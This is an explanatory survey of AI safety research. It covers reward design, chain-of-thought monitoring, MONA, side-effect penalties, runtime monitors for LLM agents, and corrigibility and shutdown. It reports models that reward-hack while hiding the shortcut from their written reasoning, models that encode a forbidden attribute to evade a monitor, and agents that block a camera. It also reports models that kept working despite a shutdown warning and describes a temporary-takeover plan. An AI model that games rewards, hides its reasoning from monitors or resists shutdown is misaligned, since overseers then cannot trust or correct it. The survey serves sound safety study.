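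Noise makes a single score even less informative. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a hard case in which one of two actions is slightly better at each step, but the learner sees only one all-or-nothing score for the whole run, which on average equals the run's true total. If there are 20 steps, and the better action earns 0.6 and the worse one 0.4, the score is either 20 or 0. Replacing one worse action with the better one then raises the chance of getting 20 by one percentage point.

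A learner given the reward for each step could identify all 20 better actions from one run. Given only the exact total for each run, it could identify them from 21 suitably varied runs by solving for the 21 unknowns. Given only the all-or-nothing score, it would need about 40,000 random runs before the estimated effect of one action was twice its standard error.

An agent that collects its own data must also find good runs before it can learn from them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that can learn from one score per run under certain conditions. It also shows that methods that exploit a well-behaved reward structure can fail badly when the agent no longer sees the reward for each step.

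### The route taken and the route reported

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a convenient record of their steps. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* presents reading it as a promising way to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut its designers didn't want. One of its examples involves an agent that was supposed to fix a small code repository.

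But Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning needn't match the computation inside it. If training penalises the model for writing about a shortcut, the model can get more reward by changing the text while still taking the shortcut.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

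| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. The silent hacks would have about quadrupled, while the open ones fell by about a tenth.

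In a comparable Google run, where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the amount of writing about hacks stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. The published comparison doesn't show whether it also caused the rise in hacking. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, but Google cites it as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

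In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a similar policy. During reinforcement learning, his team rewards a model for its actions and never looks at its reasoning, because scoring the reasoning could teach the model to trick the grader. He concedes that earlier training, in which the model imitates examples, still puts some pressure on the reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that it's accurate. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models learned to cheat on their tasks while writing as though they were solving them. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs. One plausible explanation is that the original model wrote ordinary problem-solving text, so the penalty favoured keeping that text even when the model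 went on to cheat.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that rewarding an agent only for its actions can also distort its reasoning. Suppose an agent reasons that a customer is obviously genuine, skips the identity check and earns a reward. Training then makes the agent more likely to make the same excuse and skip the check again, although nobody scored the excuse.

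Baum's main argument is about monitors that miss some violations. If an agent gains 1 point by skipping a check and loses 5 when the monitor notices, skipping raises its average score whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of cases. An agent caught 30% of the time loses half a point on average by skipping, but if it learns to evade the monitor and is caught only 10% of the time, it gains half a point. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. A better monitor or a larger penalty raises the expected penalty for breaking the rule, but in Baum's view this only continues a cycle in which the agent learns new ways to evade the monitor and developers have to respond again.

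This is another reason for the shop to score records that the agent can't write itself, because rewarding the sentence "I have verified the customer" would only teach the agent to write that sentence, not to verify the customer.

### Approving steps by foresight

Even when designers score each step, an agent may use an early step to make a later score easier to earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives early actions credit for the rewards that follow them.

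In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose cutting that link. The reward for each action depends only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so how the plan turns out has no effect on the reward for earlier steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but only because the overseer approves each step in advance.

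The researchers tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program. It earned points for correct tests and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

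With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The monitor did not detect this, but changing the nationality made the model's decisions much less accurate, which showed that they depended on the nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

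The monitor didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty and *rewarded* mentions of nationality, yet the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned.

The last setting was a small grid on which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the run ended once it detected a box going in. An agent that took enough future steps into account learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, earning 2 points, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task. Even with very noisy approval, they found a range of how far ahead it could look and still succeed without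 blocking the camera.

In the experiments with language models, ordinary training and MONA used exactly the same scores for each step, so process supervision alone was not enough to prevent the hacks. The hacks depended on whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

Approval of a step also has to be independent of what happens after it. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. Methods that derive step scores from final answers have the same weakness, even if they need far fewer human labels.

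MONA has a disadvantage when the best plan is one people don't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, this limitation makes the agent weaker with no benefit in return. The limitation may be worth accepting when the score is unreliable and a surprising plan could just as well be a way of cheating.

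Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for much more capable systems, which might learn to evade a monitor instead of giving up the behaviour it penalises.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers therefore advise making each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. If the shop's agent falsely logs "customer confirmed", MONA removes any credit the entry would earn from the refund that follows. But an overseer who reads only the entry may approve it, and the agent would then learn to write it.

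## How should repaired harm and lucky escapes be counted and prevented?

Suppose a household robot breaks a vase while carrying a box, then buys an identical vase and puts it in the same place before its owner comes home. Comparing the room at the start and end would show no damage. If the state also includes the owner's bank balance, the comparison shows the cost of a vase, but not the hour of broken glass on the floor. The shop's agent might cancel the wrong customer's order, notice the mistake and place the order again. The final database could match the target, even though that customer had no order for ten minutes and might have lost the last item in stock.

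A designer can make such runs score lower by listing possible harms and deducting points for each, as the shop does for unchecked refunds, but nobody can list everything a robot might break. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects, which are changes to the world that the task doesn't require.

### Comparing the world with what it would have been

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty at every step:

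total reward = task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state used for comparison, the deviation measure *d* gives the size of the difference, and β sets how much differences matter. Since deviations are penalized rather than forbidden, the agent can still make changes that its task needs. For example, breaking eggs is worth the penalty when the task is to make an omelette, but breaking a vase to shorten a walk slightly is not.

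If the baseline is the starting state, which is an obvious choice, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without touching the dish. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the person would otherwise have eaten it, which is irreversible.

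The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward offsetting, in which an agent undoes the good effect of its own task. In another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt to break.

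Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this with a stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once. To see the difference, suppose a run lasts 20 steps and the agent loses 2 points each time the penalty counts a deviation:

| Run | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
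|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and keeps it safe | 50 − 20 × 2 = 10 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Takes it off, then puts it back 5 steps later | 50 − 5 × 2 = 40 | 50 − 2 × 2 = 46 |

Putting the vase back does no immediate damage, so the stepwise comparison has to include what would happen later if the agent then did nothing. Otherwise, by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is already part of the baseline and the agent is never penalized for it.

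The same two baselines give awkward results for the robot that broke a vase and replaced it. With the inaction baseline, the robot loses 2 points for every step the vase is broken, so it loses 10 points if it replaces the vase after 5 steps and 40 if it leaves it broken for all 20. With the stepwise baseline, the robot loses 2 points for breaking the vase and gains nothing by replacing it. If the measure penalizes improvements as well as losses, the robot loses another 2 points for replacing the vase.

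The inaction baseline encourages both repairs and offsetting because both bring the world back to where it would have been without the agent. To encourage only repairs, the designer has to specify that an intact vase is better than a broken one, and these penalties were meant to make such specifications unnecessary. A separate bonus for repairs is also risky. If it is larger than the penalty for a breakage, the robot can earn points by repeatedly breaking and replacing vases.

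### Measuring the size of a change

The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, which measures how hard it is for the agent to return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make the baseline impossible to reach, so this measure penalizes them equally. Krakovna and colleagues show the same problem with a box that blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down into a corner is quickest, but nobody can then get it out. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position, so both routes get the maximum penalty and the agent takes the quicker one.

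Relative reachability instead averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. The route that puts it there therefore gets a larger penalty, and the agent in the experiment chose the longer route.

Under this measure, harm that someone could repair counts for little, whether or not anyone repairs it. If the measure records only whether a state is reachable at all, breaking a replaceable vase counts for nothing. If it discounts reachability by 1% per step, and replacing the vase takes three steps, the states with an intact vase lose about 3% of their reachability.

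Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, considers what the agent could still achieve. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns how much reward it could earn by pursuing each one. The penalty for an action *a* in state *s* is

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is the best return available for goal *i* after that action. Suppose the agent could earn 10 on one goal and 6 on another if it did nothing, but only 4 and 6 if it pushed the box. The penalty is 6. The method divides this by the total of 16 and multiplies it by a weight λ. With the default weight of 0.67, pushing the box costs about 0.25, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

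Random goals work because damage tends to hinder many goals at once. As few as five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The baseline still mattered, since the same method failed the conveyor-belt test when Turner and colleagues used it with the inaction baseline.

All these results come from tiny grids. In its exact form, relative reachability compares every pair of states, so even 1,000 states produce a million pairs. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

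The weight λ is also hard to set. If it is too small, the agent causes damage. If it is above 1 in Turner and colleagues' grids, the agent never finishes, because ending the run removes its ability to pursue any other goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent operates, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the *Q* values with scores of any kind, so the method no longer depends on learning what the agent could achieve in a grid.

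### Disasters that didn't happen

If the robot carries the vase along the edge of a balcony and doesn't drop it, there is nothing to repair and no side effect to penalise. But the run is still worse than one in which the robot keeps away from the edge.

Testing by results alone easily misses such risks. If a route carries a 5% chance of disaster, 20 test runs all end well with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. For rare disasters, the number needed is roughly three divided by the probability:

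| Chance of disaster per run | Chance that 20 runs all end well | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Checking the agent's steps can reveal the danger much sooner than waiting for a loss. In the refund example, a loss requires both a skipped check and an impostor. Suppose the agent skips the check in 30% of conversations and 5% of customers are impostors. Only 1.5% of runs then end in a loss, so there is a 74% chance that 20 runs produce none. But there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 20 transcripts contains a skipped check. The shop can then estimate the risk by multiplying the rate of skipped checks by the rate of fraud in its other records.

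This estimate assumes that the agent skips the check as often for impostors as for everyone else. It also requires someone to know which step is dangerous. If a verification tool fails silently, the transcripts may show no more sign of a problem than the end states do.

The shop also has to decide how many points to deduct for a lucky run. Suppose a disaster is worth −1,000 points. The shop could deduct 1,000 points whenever a disaster happens, or 50 points whenever the agent takes a 5% risk of one. The average deduction is the same, so both methods rank policies identically. But in 20 risky training runs, the first method has a 36% chance of deducting nothing, which would teach the agent that the risky route carries no penalty. The second method avoids this problem by deducting 50 points on every risky run.

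Penalizing the agent for the risk is therefore better for training, provided the estimate is good. If the estimate is 5% but the true risk is 10%, the penalty is half what it should be. The penalty also needn't affect what the agent does afterwards, whereas in Machina's argument the risks already borne do affect later choices.

### A price, a limit or a ban

So far the designer has put a price on each harm. Another option is to limit the total expected harm. This is the idea behind constrained Markov decision processes, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent maximises its expected return among the policies that satisfy

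expected total harm ≤ limit.

The strictest option is an absolute ban. The three can recommend three different policies. Suppose the shop handles a batch of refund requests, the identity check never fails, and the harm is a refund to an impostor:

| Policy | Points for service | Expected harms | Points at a price of 5 per harm | Within a limit of 1? | Within a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks | 60 | 0 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
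| Skips the check for small refunds | 80 | 1 | 75 | Yes | No |
| Never checks | 100 | 4 | 80 | No | No |

At this price the agent should never check. Under the limit it should skip the check only for small refunds, and under the ban it should always check.

Any penalty between 6.67 and 20 points per harm would lead to the same choice as the limit. At 10 points, the three policies score 60, 70 and 60. If fast service becomes twice as valuable and the penalty stays at 10, they score 120, 150 and 160, and the agent stops checking altogether, whereas the limit still selects the middle policy. A penalty is suitable when the shop knows how much a harm matters compared with good service, and a limit is suitable when it knows how much harm it can tolerate.

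A limit on an average guarantees little about any single run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to apply such a limit while agents are working. For each proposed action, a policy function takes the run so far and estimates the probability of a violation. A central component keeps the expected number of violations across all of an organisation's agents within a set limit. The paper leaves open how to obtain good estimates, which is the hard part for rare disasters.

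Bans work best when they name an action the agent controls. If the identity check fails once in a million uses, an agent that pays refunds can't guarantee that it will never pay an impostor, but it can guarantee that it will never pay before checking. Bans also have to be specific. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a general ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, even if its owner wanted one.

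### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Penalties and limits influence what an agent chooses, but a monitor can also enforce a ban from outside the agent. A monitor is a program that checks each step of a run and stops the run before it breaks a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce using only the steps so far, with no information about what the program might do next.

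Schneider proves that the rules a monitor can enforce by blocking steps must be safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every breach happens by some finite point in the run and nothing later can repair it. A ban on sending messages after reading a file is one example. The monitor needs two internal states, before and after the first file is read, and it blocks all messages in the second. It tracks history like the reward machine for refunds, but it blocks the forbidden step instead of deducting points for it.

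"Never X" and "Y before X" are safety properties, because a breach is certain as soon as the agent proposes X at the wrong time. "Eventually Y" is not a safety property, because the agent might still do Y no matter how long it has gone without doing it.

| Rule | When is a breach certain? | Can blocking a step prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than $100 | When the agent proposes a larger refund | Yes |
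| Verify the customer before a refund | When the agent proposes the refund first | Yes |
| Eventually tell the customer the result | Never, while the run can continue | No |
| Tell the customer within 10 minutes | After 10 minutes of silence | No |
| Tell the customer before closing the conversation | When the agent proposes to close it | Yes |

Adding a deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happen into a safety property. Schneider's example is a maximum waiting time for access to a resource. But a monitor can't always prevent a breach it can detect. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can block a refund, but it can't stop the clock or keep the customer from hanging up. The last rule in the table doesn't depend on the clock because it ties the duty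 to something the agent does.

This also explains why repaired harm is hard to police. Suppose the shop requires the agent to eventually reverse any mistaken cancellation. When the agent cancels the wrong order, it hasn't broken the rule yet, so a monitor has no grounds to intervene. The shop could instead enforce a stricter rule, "never cancel an order the customer didn't name". Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but may block acceptable runs. A monitor could even enforce every safety rule by blocking everything.

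Some rules depend on more than one run, such as a rule that an applicant's nationality mustn't influence a loan decision. Schneider shows that a monitor can't enforce such information-flow rules exactly, because a single run doesn't show whether the agent has broken them.

### From shields to language-model agents

Reinforcement learning researchers developed a similar method called shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the designer writes the rules in temporal logic, and an algorithm builds a shield that keeps the agent from breaking them, even while it is still learning. The shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every experiment, and often better. The main disadvantage is that the designer needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

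Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax that requirement. The designer gives a range of probabilities for each outcome of an action, and the agent can narrow these ranges by sampling. The shield then ensures that the rule holds with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%, even in the worst case within the ranges. They prove that the shield allows every policy that meets this standard and no others, so it doesn't make the agent more cautious than the standard requires.

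A customer-service agent rarely comes with such a model, so recent systems for language models mostly check tool calls against written rules. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For instance, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount is above a threshold, the system asks the user to confirm. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records messages, tool calls and their results, and tracks which of these may depend on others. It checks each action before the action can have any outside effect, and returns an explanation to the agent if it blocks one.

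*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the order of events. In one of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether actions follow the rules, looked up the order and disclosed its details before verifying her identity. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, prevents this by letting an agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer who owns it. If the rule didn't check ownership, verifying one customer would give access to everybody's orders.

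Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses a logic solver to check whether the run could still follow every rule. If not, the agent has to generate a different call. The table gives the results on the ordinary tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Agent and tasks | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
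|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in every run, and the number of completed tasks rose. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, which counted a run as a failure if it broke a rule, even when it reached the right result. The main drawback was speed, with Qwen3-32B taking 44% longer per task (about eight minutes instead of five and a half).

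The 100% applies to the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them and to the events in Agent-C's record. That record shows customer consent as a call to a special tool that notes the approval, so the guarantee covers the note, not what the customer said.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar gain from simpler software that checks each proposed change to the database. With these checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the airline tasks in τ²-bench rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In many of the failures without them, the tool accepted a change that the rules prohibited, and the agent received no error message. When the software blocked such a change, the agent could detect the problem in time to correct it.

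### When blocking isn't enough

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had much less success using a language model as the verifier. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on Yao and colleagues' tasks. In retail, the verifier intercepted 94% of the rule-breaking tool calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed. Yet the agent completed only 0.6% of the tasks without a violation, and another 20.9% with one.

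*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites this result as evidence that blocking single actions doesn't make whole tasks safe. That is fair, but the verifier didn't cause the low figure. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B completed no retail tasks cleanly and had almost the same overall success rate, 21.2%. The agents seldom found an acceptable alternative after the verifier rejected an action. Most of the retail violations concerned where the agent's data had come from, which Sah and colleagues recommend checking with ordinary software because a language model does it unreliably.

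The system with the verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. It used some of those on a planning stage that the simpler agent didn't have, so adding only the verifier would have taken fewer.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that get stuck after being blocked. In its example, an assistant that books business trips must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. Without supervision, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

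If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check as the next call. MENTOR finds such suggestions by treating the run as a game between the agent and its environment. It works out in advance which calls would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the agent closer to finishing.

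MENTOR also enforces duties. Booking the trip is an open duty from the start, and while it remains open, MENTOR blocks the call that ends the run. This turns "eventually book the trip" into "book the trip before finishing", which a monitor can enforce. So that the block can't last forever, the run ends anyway after a preset number of calls.

Anand and colleagues measured how often agents completed a task in compliance with the rules on all five attempts:

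| Agent and tasks | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 55% | 64% |

The retail and airline tasks were adapted from τ²-bench because MENTOR checks only tool calls and isn't suitable for tasks that require conversation with a person. The refund example would therefore need other safeguards as well, because the agent has to explain the refund accurately and get the customer's consent. In one set of tests, the most expensive model that Anand and colleagues used to interpret requests and tool outputs added at most 1.2 US cents per task.

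All these systems depend on correct translation of the written rules, which Dantas and colleagues regard as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had better results on the retail rules, where a translation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as well as their own. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and found that compliance dropped with weaker translators. The evidence on both sides is limited, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their survey's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

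A monitor with a mistranslated rule will enforce the wrong rule every time. To catch such mistakes, MENTOR uses one model to translate the rules and another to write example runs and label them as compliant or not, then looks for disagreements between the two. A shop with only a few hard rules can do this by hand. Its monitor should allow run A, block the refund in run B, and block a run in which the agent pays first and verifies afterwards.

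## Do preferences about the route make an agent easier to shut down?

If a monitor fails or the agent gets round it, people need to be able to switch the agent off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts such correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

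### Why a distant goal gives an agent a reason to stay on

An agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist in ten years has a reason to gather money and influence. It also has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't fear shutdown or value its own existence, because being shut down would mean fewer paperclips. Most distant goals give an agent these same reasons. They are much weaker for an agent that cares only about the next five seconds, since few attempts to gain control bring any benefit that quickly.

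Thorstad objects that this argument considers one goal at a time. An agent that wants paperclips may also want to respect people's wishes, and whether it resists shutdown then depends on how much each goal matters to it. Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence limited. In one study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

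Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance to shutdown in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Some of that resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But the experiment involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would do if much more depended on its staying on.

### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Designers could also give the paperclip agent the goal that people end up in control. The agent might then lock everyone out of its systems, make paperclips undisturbed for nine years and hand back control just before the deadline. Like the robot that replaces a broken vase, it would leave an end state that looks fine. The goal that people *remain* in control rules out this plan because it applies to every moment up to the deadline.

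One proposed design makes this preference part of how the agent plans. The agent judges how well each plan fits the idea "there will be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "people remain in control", then combines the two judgements, for example by averaging them. Suppose each judgement is a score out of 100:

| Plan | Paperclips | People remain in control | Average | Average if people only need to end up in control |
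|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory and leave the off switch alone | 60 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Disable the off switch for good | 90 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Take control, then hand it back | 90 | 0 | 45 | 95 |

The agent still plans ahead and cares about results, but it picks the first plan. If its goal only requires that people end up in control, it picks the temporary takeover.

The upper limit of 100 on the paperclip score matters because, without it, a plan that made enough paperclips would outweigh a zero for control. A designer could instead reject every plan whose control score falls below some minimum.

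The most obvious objection is that nobody has defined "people remain in control" precisely. The agent would have to learn the concept from examples, as people do, and the concept may not clearly apply in unusual situations. Two campaigners who both want to save the rainforest, for example, might not notice that they mean different things by it until they consider whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count. Under the proposal, the agent should detect when a plan leads to a situation where the concept no longer clearly applies, and then rate the plan lower or ask a person. How to build such a detector is an open problem.

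Critics also worry that a strong planner would learn to fool the part of the system that recognises human control. The reply is that the agent uses this concept of control to decide what it wants, rather than being judged by it from outside. A campaigner who wants to save the rainforest would refuse a machine that merely made them believe they had saved it. Similarly, a plan to remove the agent's own concern for human control would score low on control. This reply works against deliberate deception, but a planner that searches through many plans could still find one that fits its learned concept of control even though people would recognise it as a loss of control.

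The last objection is that an agent that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about its conduct. The proposal accepts this, but points out that people care about both results and conduct and have still invented rocket engines. The loss could matter more if developers are competing and those who leave out the concern for control get better results.

### What Turner's theorems prove

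An agent that cares about the route doesn't necessarily accept shutdown more readily. Results about agents that care only about states help explain why.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that act optimally in an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the state. Suppose a robot can switch off for good, stay in room A for good or stay in room B for good, and these three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Switching off is best in two of the six possible orders. In each of those two, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for either room makes staying on the best option.

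The general proof uses the same kind of swap. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with different states in the same arrangement, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) adds the condition that the agent can reach the compared states only through those two actions. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure, because shutdown leaves the agent with a single option.

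Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off averages 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two lasting states averages 2/3, because it can take the better one. Having more options later gives no advantage to an agent that cares only about the next state, if every state's reward comes from the same distribution.

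The theorems count possible reward functions, not the ones developers are likely to use, and they assume optimal behaviour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes the optimality assumption and extends the results to any decision-maker that we can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. This includes anything whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the original theorem doesn't show that AI systems would pursue their goals with catastrophic results.

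Krakovna and Kramar apply a similar swap to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). The agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or go on to states it never saw in training. Suppose shutdown is best under some reward function. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it can keep returning to means shutdown is no longer best. With nine such states, shutdown would be best under at most one in ten of the reward functions consistent with training.

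The calculation becomes a prediction only if the agent is equally likely to have learned any of those reward functions. Thorstad considers that implausible, because it means training teaches the agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake it has never encountered. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests might do so in new situations. This is a strong objection to using the calculation as a forecast, but it doesn't establish how well the model's training on shutdown requests would carry over.

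### Preferences over histories can favour staying on even more

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern rewards for states, but a simple count shows how preferences over whole histories could make shutdown even less attractive. Suppose a robot can either switch off now or stay on for ten steps, spending each step in room A or room B.

| What the robot ranks | Outcomes with the robot off | Outcomes with the robot on | Chance that a random ranking puts shutdown first |
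|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Histories of where it was | 1 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 1 in 1,025 |
| Histories of where it was and what it chose | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 in 2 |

The last row follows from a formal convention. Turner and colleagues define a terminal state as one where every action leads back to the same state, so the robot keeps choosing actions after shutdown even though they have no effect. If those choices count as part of the history, shutdown no longer leaves the robot with fewer possible histories.

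Designers don't pick rankings at random, so the count doesn't predict how a real agent would behave. But it does show that a preference over histories isn't safe just because it concerns the route. An agent with an elaborate preference about its own movements, for example, may need to stay on for years to satisfy it. A preference for people to remain in control instead concerns one feature of the route that matters for shutdown.

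### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 gives another reason to consider the route. As Thorstad explains, the theorem shows that an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing a shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that objects to tampering.

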